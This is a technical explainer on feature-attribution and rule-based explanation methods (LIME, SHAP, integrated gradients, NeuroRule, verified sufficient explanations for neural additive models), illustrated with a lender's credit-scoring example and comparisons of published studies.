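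The generalized linear rule model, which adds up weighted rules without a neural network, was almost as accurate as the large truth-table model at a thousandth of its size. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that it offers a better trade-off, although it could not handle their genetic datasets, which had more than 20,000 features. On the loan data, even logistic regression had an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.800 for the large truth-table model, so a lender would gain almost nothing from the 807 rules. This fits the finding from Aletheia that one linear model was enough for FICO's data.

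Developers can also extract rules from a network that has no such structure. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rules that imitate a trained network and favours shorter sets, because the most accurate rule sets learned directly from data are often too complex to explain much. It doesn't need the original training data, since it can run the network on sampled inputs. The rules only approximate the network, so an analyst has to measure how often the two agree before using the rules to explain the network's decisions.

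## Attributing a black box's predictions afterwards

NeuroRule extracts rules that imitate a whole network. It is more common to explain one prediction at a time by calculating an attribution for each feature. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all do this for a trained model, but they calculate different quantities. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near the case being explained. SHAP averages how much the expected prediction changes when each feature is revealed. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

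### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or changing values in a row of a table.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with a limited number of features to the black box's outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

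In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the case, z is an altered copy of x, and d is the distance between x and z. The penalty Ω keeps g simple, and the analyst chooses the width σ. A copy at distance σ from the case has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

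Suppose an analyst applied LIME to the lender's original additive model without knowing its formula. The model adds 1.2 to the score for two late payments and 0.5 for one, so LIME would fit a coefficient of about 0.7 per late payment to copies of the applicant with one or two. This coefficient is the slope of the curve near the applicant, not the 1.2 that the model adds.

### SHAP and the Shapley value

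Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts from the average prediction, when the analyst knows nothing about the applicant. The analyst then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because the changes can depend on the order, the Shapley value averages them over all orders:

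φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out feature i

Here m is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected output when the analyst knows only the features in S. The factorials give the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Analysts usually estimate v(S) by keeping the applicant's values for S, filling in the other features from other borrowers' records, and averaging the outputs, which gives a marginal expectation.

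For the lender's original model, v is −2.0 when the analyst knows nothing, because every module averages zero. Revealing the late payments replaces an average of zero with +1.2, whatever else the analyst knows. The Shapley values are therefore the module outputs: +0.9 for debt, +1.2 for late payments and +0.4 for credit history.

The pair module adds +0.6 for this applicant. If the features are independent and the lender has purified the module, it averages zero whenever either feature is unknown. The +0.6 then appears only when the analyst reveals the later of the two features.

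| Order | Debt | Late payments | Credit history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt before late payments (3 of 6 orders) | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| Late payments before debt (3 of 6 orders) | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +3.1 |

The Shapley values correctly add up to the change in score from −2.0 to 1.1, but they no longer show the interaction. A model without interactions, whose modules gave +1.2, +1.5 and +0.4, would have the same Shapley values. The difference between the models matters if the applicant proves that one late payment never happened. The attribution for debt in the model with the pair module then falls from 1.2 to 1.05, although the applicant's debts have not changed.

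Shapley values can also divide up the probability of default, where a feature's effect depends on the order in which features are added. In the original model, the values are 18.0 percentage points for debt, 24.5 for late payments and 7.8 for credit history. They add up to the rise from 11.9% for a reference borrower, whose modules all output zero, to 62.2% for the applicant. But the 7.8 points are an average over orders, so this is not necessarily the amount by which a longer credit history would lower the applicant's probability.

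An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. The lender has 8 sets, but a model with 20 features has more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples sets and estimates all the Shapley values together with a weighted linear regression. A set of s features has the weight

(m − 1) / [ C(m, s) · s · (m − s) ]

where C(m, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with these weights and no penalty on complexity.

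Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given v, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME with its usual weights can violate the first property, the third, or both. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even for additive models.

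### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as a feature changes, and it takes little computation to calculate for a neural network. But the gradient at the case being explained can be zero even for an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. The gradient is zero at x = 2, although raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

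Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software calculates the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies by the feature's change from the baseline. For a continuous function whose gradient exists almost everywhere, the exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, and they advise developers to check that the two are close. The attributions would not add up this way for the lender's two-rule model, because its score jumps at 5 years of history and the gradients don't reflect the jump.

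In an additive model, each integral is the change in one module's output. If the baseline borrower has no late payments, the module outputs −0.45 for the baseline and 1.2 for the applicant, so the applicant's two late payments receive 1.2 − (−0.45) = +1.65. The Shapley value was +1.2 because it compares the applicant with the average borrower.

When features interact, integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can give different attributions even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always the smaller number, so it assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second number changes, so each number gets 1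 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

### Why correlated features change the answer

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, which averages only over cases that match the applicant on S. Because this is hard to estimate, Kernel SHAP assumes that the features are independent and uses marginal expectations instead. The two expectations agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ even for an additive model.

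The late-fee example shows how. Models A, B and C make identical predictions for every borrower in the lender's data, where fees are always $30 per late payment. Assume that debts and credit history are independent of both features. An applicant with two late payments and $60 in fees would receive these Shapley values:

| Model | Marginal: late payments / fees | Conditional: late payments / fees |
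|---|---|---|
| A, uses only late payments | +1.2 / 0 | +0.6 / +0.6 |
| B, uses both equally | +0.6 / +0.6 | +0.6 / +0.6 |
| C, uses them in opposite directions | −1.2 / +2.4 | +0.6 / +0.6 |

With conditional expectations, learning about the fees also reveals the late payments. Whichever feature comes first receives the whole +1.2, and the other receives nothing. Averaged over both orders, the fees get +0.6 even in model A, which ignores them. Marginal expectations correctly separate the three models, but only by using the model's output for impossible borrowers, such as someone with two late payments and no fees.

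An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses the fees needs marginal values. Conditional values show which facts carry information about default, but not which features the model uses.

Conditional Shapley values also can't be drawn as one curve per feature. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) gives the example of the sum x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is 0.5, the conditional Shapley value of x₁ is 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the conditional attributions are +2.5 and −0.5, while the marginal ones are +2 and 0. The conditional attribution to x₂ is negative because its value of 0 is lower than the 1 expected when x₁ = 2.

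### Shapley values as a compressed additive model

Bordt and von Luxburg's main result connects Shapley values to additive models with interactions. Any function of m features is a constant plus single-feature effects, pair effects, three-feature effects and so on up to one effect of all m features together. There are many ways to divide a function like this, and the choice of v selects one of them. For a pair, the effect is

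fᵢⱼ = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(nothing)

In the lender's model with the pair module, this is 0.7 − (−1.1) − (−0.8) + (−2.0) = 0.6, exactly the pair module's output. The Shapley value then divides every effect equally among the features involved:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/m) · (the effect of all features together)

Readers who have only the φ values cannot undo this division. A feature can even have zero attribution while taking part in large interactions that cancel out.

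To show interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which include separate terms for groups of up to n features. They prove that n-Shapley values with marginal expectations exactly recover the parts of a model whose interactions involve at most n features, however strongly the features depend on one another. With conditional expectations, the proof requires independent features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they recover a model that has only single-feature modules. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on travel data and applied Kernel SHAP, the attributions for one feature lay almost exactly on its true curve.

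SHAP is redundant for the score of a neural additive model without interactions, although checking that its attributions agree with the model's own terms is a useful test of the software. For a black box, two people of the same age can receive different attributions for age, because the Shapley value includes a share of age's interactions with their other features. Plotting these attributions against age therefore gives scattered points instead of a single curve.

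Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values do not depend on the function's behaviour near the case being explained. If the model is additive, Shapley values can recover a step or a wave exactly. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common description of SHAP by grouping it with LIME and integrated gradients as methods that assume nearly linear behaviour around the case, which is fair for LIME but not for SHAP.

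Recovering interactions from a black box can require a lot of computation. Bordt and von Luxburg tested their method on artificial checkerboard patterns with ten features. They could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-feature interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required too many samples to be practical. Using too few samples also produced false interactions among smaller groups of features.

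### The settings behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report the settings used to produce them. The table shows how the main settings can change the lender's explanations.

| Setting | Method | Effect in the lender's examples |
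|---|---|---|
| Width of the neighbourhood | LIME | In the two-rule model, the applicant's 3 years of credit history get a weight of about zero if nearly all the nearby copies are under 5 years, and a negative weight if many are over 5 |
| Background data | SHAP | In the simpler lender's model, high debt and late payments get +0.9 each if the four groups of borrowers are equally large, but +0.66 and +1.62 if only 10% of borrowers have late payments |
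| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Two late payments get +1.65 compared with none, but +0.7 compared with one |
| Conditional or marginal expectation | SHAP | Late fees that the model ignores get +0.6 or 0 |
| Number of samples or steps | All three | With too few, LIME and Kernel SHAP give different answers each time, and integrated gradients may not add up |

Each of these answers is correct for its own comparison, except those computed from too few samples. But "late payments: +1.65" looks like a fact about the applicant, when it is a comparison with a particular baseline. A lender whose interests conflict with the applicant's could also pick the settings that produce the most convenient reason.

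A baseline should represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. Zero debt and zero years of history would describe a very unusual borrower. Using real records as background data can avoid this. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a study of income predictions, Patel (2026) used 40 real rows instead of averaged ones. The data stored occupations as numbers, so averaging could have produced a record with no valid occupation.

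LIME's default settings can also change what its coefficients mean. Patel notes that its software for tabular data sorts the values of every continuous feature into four ranges unless the user turns this off. The coefficient then describes the effect of being in a range, such as the top quarter of debt ratios, instead of the effect of a small increase.

### How much the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, the order of those features and the signs of their attributions. Nearly all thought the sizes of the attributions could not be compared between methods.

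The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods. One test used a network that predicted from seven features whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so the two methods tended to order those defendants' features in opposite ways. Too little sampling is unlikely to be the cause, because Kernel SHAP used all 128 sets of features and the researchers increased the samples for the other sampling methods until the results settled.

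Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features, and stronger still for a network that classified news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words had the same position in both lists. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they used the same image segments as features.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods define attribution differently. In a linear model, the plain gradient of a feature is its coefficient, while integrated gradients multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline. A feature with a large coefficient but a value equal to the baseline can rank at the top by plain gradient and at the bottom by integrated gradients, and neither ranking is wrong. Krishna and colleagues found consistently strong disagreement between these two methods on the COMPAS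 data. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

This doesn't help practitioners who mix the methods without knowing what each one measures. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners who had met the problem at work how they resolved it. Of the 14 who answered, 7 relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method, 5 had no clear way to decide, and 2 suggested measuring fidelity or something similar. The first two groups, 12 people in total, are the 86% who the paper says used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

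Credit models show the same problem. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but agreed only weakly on the order of those eight (a rank correlation of 0.43, not statistically significant with so few features). LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper warns against averaging such rankings, because the result depends on how the analyst rescales them and is not a real consensus.

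Patel measured how much attributions change when a developer rounds a feature. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then divided ages into 3, 5 or 10 ranges and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its range, without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45% to 94% of the 120, depending on the ranges, SHAP's attribution for age changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same.

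An attribution changed "substantially" if the change was larger than 95% of those that occurred when Patel ran SHAP again on the same model. This is a low bar, because SHAP was fairly stable between runs. The order of the features hardly changed, and the rounding also altered the probabilities that SHAP was explaining, so the result is a reason not to read much into the exact size of an attribution, but it isn't evidence that SHAP failed.

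LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. In four of the six rounding tests, rounding changed LIME's attribution for age by no more than this random variation. The comparison favoured SHAP because it ran the model on up to 60,000 rows per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Still, an applicant who asked for a LIME explanation twice could receive different numbers for the same decision. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

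Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that models with matching predictions often had different attributions if they belonged to different classes, such as trees and neural networks. The attribution method may be correct in such cases. Models A, B and C also make the same predictions from different features, and marginal Shapley values correctly give them different attributions. An attribution therefore explains one model and cannot establish why borrowers default.

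*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. Training this way also gives up the convenience of explaining a model without retraining it.

### What attributions are good for

LIME and Kernel SHAP work with almost any model, including one that belongs to another company. Integrated gradients does not work with decision trees, which have no useful gradients, but it takes far fewer runs of the model than an exact Shapley calculation.

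The best evidence that attribution methods are useful comes from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On new web pages on the same subjects, its accuracy was 57%. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the held-out posts (89%) but higher on the web pages (69%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy on held-out posts would have chosen the worse model.

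Crowd workers who saw explanations from both models were good at picking the better one. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words for the developers to delete. After three rounds, totaling about 11 minutes of work per path, the retrained models did much better on the web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad image model that labelled an animal a wolf whenever the picture contained snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the model before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group and the fault was glaring, so it provides little evidence about subtler faults.

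Integrated gradients exposed a less obvious flaw in a chemistry network. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

In each of these cases, developers used the attribution as a lead, which they could test by inspecting the network or retraining the model. They could tolerate some error, because a false lead would only have wasted their time. A rejected applicant usually cannot run such a test, and may spend months correcting the wrong thing.

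## Checking that an explanation matches the model

A lender can test an explanation before sending it to an applicant by running the model on as many altered cases as it likes. These tests measure the explanation's fidelity to the model, not the accuracy of the model's predictions about borrowers.

### Tests a lender can run

LIME and similar methods build a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the black box, so an obvious test is to compare the two. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines their disagreement as

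D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

Here f(X) is the black box's probability for a case X, g(X) is the surrogate's, and E is the average over a distribution of cases that the analyst chooses. D depends on that choice. Suppose a surrogate copies the first of the lender's two rules, which applies to credit histories under 5 years. If every test case has a short history, D is zero. If half of the test cases match the applicant except that their histories are longer than 5 years, the surrogate gives those cases a 62% probability of default while the black box gives 29%, and D rises to 0.056.

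Linear surrogates can fit a model badly even near the case being explained. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), linear LIME had a fidelity score of 0.297 on the California housing data, while a surrogate built like a decision tree scored 0.960. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that surrogates could match a network closely and still miss what made the network more accurate than simpler models. Several of them predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that models can agree in their predictions but not in their attributions.

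Other tests remove features and record how the prediction changes. Sarpong and Commey describe one version that removes the features with the largest attributions, which should change the prediction a lot, and another that keeps only those features, which should change it little. They also warn against treating attributions that add up to the correct total as evidence of fidelity. SHAP and integrated gradients produce such attributions by construction.

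The model needs some value in place of a removed feature, and the choice of value can reverse a ranking. In the lender's original model, late payments add 1.2 to the applicant's score and debt adds 0.9. If the analyst replaces each module's output with its average of zero, removing late payments lowers the score more. If the analyst instead sets the features themselves to zero, the late-payment module gives −0.45, so the score drops by 1.65. If the debt module gives −1.0 for a borrower with no debt, removing debt lowers the score by 1.9, and debt ranks first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacement value heavily affected how attribution methods for images ranked in two popular removal tests.

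Removing features also creates cases unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a response called remove-and-retrain, in which the analyst trains the model again on data without the features. This avoids the unfamiliar cases, but the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. Model A in the late-fee example uses only late payments. A model retrained without them would use the fees instead and predict equally well, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that late payments had not mattered to model A.

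Some removal tests can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) removed between 3 and 82 features from several models. For XGBoost, the fidelity score stayed at about 0.62 regardless of how many features were removed or whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. For a neural network, the two methods' scores differed with 3 features removed (0.839 for SHAP and 0.984 for LIME) but were almost identical with 82 removed.

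An explanation method can be stable without being faithful to the model. For example, a method that gave every applicant the same numbers would be perfectly stable, even if those numbers didn't reflect how the model made its predictions. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME was the most robust of three methods but had low faithfulness.

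Randomization tests check whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and then recomputed the explanations. Some methods that highlight parts of an image, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights or the training data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a complementary test that alters a network without changing its behaviour and checks whether the explanation stays the same, as it should. Failing a randomization test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, because a method that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would also pass.

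Researchers can also generate data from a known formula and check whether an explanation recovers it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) objects that many such tests on tabular data define the correct explanation independently of the model. If the formula used only late payments, training could still produce model C, which relies on fees, and the test would mark a faithful explanation of model C as wrong.

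Synthetic tests have exposed a weakness in networks that produce their own explanations. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network that generates a separate linear formula for each case. The network uses each formula's coefficients, but the formula can change so quickly from case to case that the coefficients are a poor guide to nearby cases. On the most complex synthetic dataset, the correlation between the network's feature rankings and the Shapley values was only 0.34. Training with a penalty for poor local fidelity raised it to 0.81.

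### Why a correct attribution can leave the question open

An applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 45% may want to know whether paying off some debt would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions cannot reliably answer such questions, even when the software computes them perfectly. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

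- A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline data.
- A linear method, applied to a sum of single-feature functions, gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem considers two possible behaviours of the model near a case, for example that the score rises with debt or that it falls. Someone who sees only the attribution has to decide which is true. Specificity is the probability of recognizing the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. For any decision method based only on the attribution,

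specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well. Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and someone who always gives the first answer gets 1 and 0.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the case, and some baseline data must lie in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the question is about. Second, the class of models must include functions that follow either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and it is possible to tell how they behave from their attributions.

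In the lender's model, for example, the debt module's SHAP value is its output for the applicant minus its average output. Two curves that average zero over all borrowers could both give +0.9 at a debt ratio of 45%, even if one rises at that point and the other falls. The applicant should reduce debt under the first curve but not under the second, yet the SHAP value is the same. The additive structure therefore helps only people who can see the whole curve.

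The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, given certain baseline data. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output and whether small changes mattered at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

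*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends attributions to groups of features. The lender's "+0.6 for debt and late payments together" is one such attribution.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to ask the model directly. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Checking n random points never raises a false alarm and detects the change with probability

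1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five checks are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of checks needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. With the same settings and ten features, the analyst needs roughly 20,000 checks to exceed 90%. But for a single question about a single feature, running the model again takes less computation than calculating an attribution and is more reliable.

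### An exact breakdown with hard questions left over

An additive model's contributions are exact, so they need none of these fidelity tests. But an applicant might ask which facts were enough to cause the refusal. The answer is a sufficient explanation, which is a set of features that, if held fixed, keep the decision the same whatever values the other features take within stated ranges. To check such an explanation, the lender has to know the lowest output that each of the other features' modules can produce within its feature's range.

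Reading that value off a chart is risky because software draws the curve by evaluating the module at many points and joining them, which can miss a narrow dip between two points. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations using 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each mathematical proof. They then checked the results with a verifier, software that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a range. Only 31% of the sampled explanations passed on credit data and 25% on FICO's home-equity loans (HELOC). The sampled explanations were also too short, averaging 3.0 features on HELOC, while the smallest proven ones averaged 5.6. Sampling was faster, though, taking 7 seconds per explanation instead of 318.

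How hard such questions are in general depends on the features and the modules. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues classify these questions by worst-case computing time. In the table, a question is "easy" if this time grows only moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" if no algorithm can guarantee such growth under standard assumptions in computer science.

| Question about an additive model | Each feature takes few values | Continuous features, spline modules | Continuous features, neural or boosted-tree modules |
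|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change could reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the score? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What are the Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

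If a feature takes few values, the computer can find the module's lowest point by trying each one. The lender's late-payment module has only three possible inputs (0, 1 and 2 payments), so its complexity doesn't matter. For a spline, which joins simple polynomials, a formula gives the lowest point. A neural module with a continuous input has neither advantage, because even a network with one input can be so complicated that its lowest point is hard to find.

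Shapley values are easier to compute for the score than for the decision because the score is a sum, so the computer can handle one module at a time. The decision depends on whether the whole sum passes a threshold, so the modules can't be handled separately. For features with few values, it is hard to establish that one is irrelevant to the decision because the computer has to check whether any combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for that one to matter.

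These are worst-case results, and some common shortcuts avoid them. Shapley values for a neural module's score are hard to compute when the calculation averages the module over a whole range of inputs, but analysts usually average over a fixed list of, say, 100 borrowers, which takes only 100 evaluations of the module. Developers can also sort continuous features into bins before training, as DNAMite does, which moves their model into the easy column. Bassan and colleagues show that storing the model's numbers with less precision makes the Shapley values of decisions manageable to compute if the features take few values.

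The same paper compares additive models with unrestricted networks. Every question in the table is hard for an unrestricted network, even when the features take few values. With continuous features, the neural additive model has a proven advantage on only one question, the smallest sufficient set.

### Finding the smallest sufficient explanation

The applicant's score is 0.5, and the lender refuses any loan with a score of 0 or more. Suppose that within the stated range, the debt module can fall by at most 0.20, the late-payment module by 0.45 and the credit-history module by 0.10. The range allows the number of late payments to change by less than one, which is possible because the module accepts the count as a continuous number. If all three features can vary, the score can fall by 0.75, to −0.25, which would reverse the refusal. If late payments stay fixed, the other two can lower the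 score by only 0.30, to 0.20. "Two late payments" is therefore a sufficient explanation on its own. Neither of the other features is sufficient alone, because the score could reach −0.05 with only debt fixed and −0.15 with only credit history fixed.

Earlier methods used a greedy search, which starts with all the features and drops any it can do without. The result depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests late payments first, it drops them, because a fall of 0.45 still leaves the score at 0.05. It then has to keep both debt and credit history. Neither is sufficient alone, but the pair is twice as large as the best explanation.

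The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* avoids this in three steps:

1. Bound how far each module can fall. The verifier answers questions such as "does this module stay above 0.9 throughout the range?", and each answer halves the interval that contains the true minimum. The modules are small and separate, so computers can process them in parallel.
2. Sort the features by their possible falls. The bounds only have to be tight enough to settle the order. For the applicant, falls of 0.05 to 0.12 for credit history, 0.15 to 0.25 for debt and 0.40 to 0.50 for late payments would be enough.
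3. Search for the cut-off. The algorithm lets the features with the smallest falls vary and keeps the rest fixed. It finds the largest number that can vary by repeatedly halving the list, and the verifier checks the whole model each time.

The sorting guarantees the smallest sufficient set. If a sufficient set contains debt but not late payments, which can lower the score more, replacing debt with late payments leaves less room for the score to fall, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeating such swaps turns any smallest set into one of the same size that consists of the features with the largest possible falls.

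Bassan and colleagues prove in this February 2026 paper that, after parallel preprocessing, the search needs a number of queries to the full model proportional to log n, where n is the number of features. With one processor per feature, the number of preprocessing rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the required precision. A model with 30 features has about a billion possible sets, and the search takes about five queries, compared with 30 for a greedy search. A follow-up paper from November 2026 instead describes the result as needing a linear number of verification queries. The February paper also gives a linear bound. Separating two modules whose falls are almost equal takes many rounds, but the total number of queries is at most linear in the number of bits needed to encode the model.

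The table gives the average size of the explanations and the average time to find one.

| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, features in listed order | Greedy, least sensitive features first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

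The new algorithm was much faster on the first two datasets but slower than both greedy searches on HELOC. On the credit data, a greedy search with a good order found explanations almost as short.

A sufficient explanation holds only for the range over which the other features are allowed to vary. If the range included having one fewer late payment, the late-payment module's output could fall by 0.7. Holding late payments fixed would still be sufficient, but holding debt and credit history fixed would not. A lender could also choose a range so narrow that no change within it affected the decision, and the smallest sufficient explanation would then contain no features.

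### What happens when features interact

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to models with modules for two or more features. Sorting features by how far each can lower the score no longer works, because features that share a module don't each lower it by a separate amount. Suppose the lender's module for debt and late payments stays at +0.6 if only one of them changes, but drops to 0 if both do. How far the score can fall when debt varies then depends on whether late payments can vary too.

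Refaeli and colleagues prove that even if every module is limited to some constant number of features, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. Under standard assumptions, the number of verification queries can then grow exponentially. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't establish whether the result holds for models that have only pair modules.

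One way around the problem is to require a "strongly sufficient" explanation, which is tested using the worst value of a shared feature separately for each module, even if those values differ. For example, suppose two modules output −2 and +3 when a shared feature is 0, and +3 and −2 when it is 1. The true total is always 1, so the decision cannot change. The stronger test also allows −2 and −2, a total of −4, so the explanation must include the feature. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, so the test is safe, but it can make the explanation longer than necessary.

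Treating the modules separately reduces the problem to keeping the sum of their worst-case drops no larger than the distance between the score and the threshold. A verifier bounds the drops, and an optimization program looks for the fewest features that meet this limit. It solves the problem with the optimistic bounds and again with the pessimistic ones, tightening the bounds until both solutions have the same number of features.

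The other way is to keep the interactions sparse. The algorithm merges all modules that share features, directly or through a chain of other modules, into one group. In the lender's model, debt and late payments form one group and credit history forms another. The groups have no features in common, so the algorithm can treat each as a single module and find the smallest ordinary sufficient explanation. This works only if the groups stay small, because the number of combinations to check doubles with every feature in a group. Adding a module that combines late payments and credit history would put all three features in one group. A model such as the GAMI-Net for bike rentals, which has 20 pairs, could easily end up with one large group.

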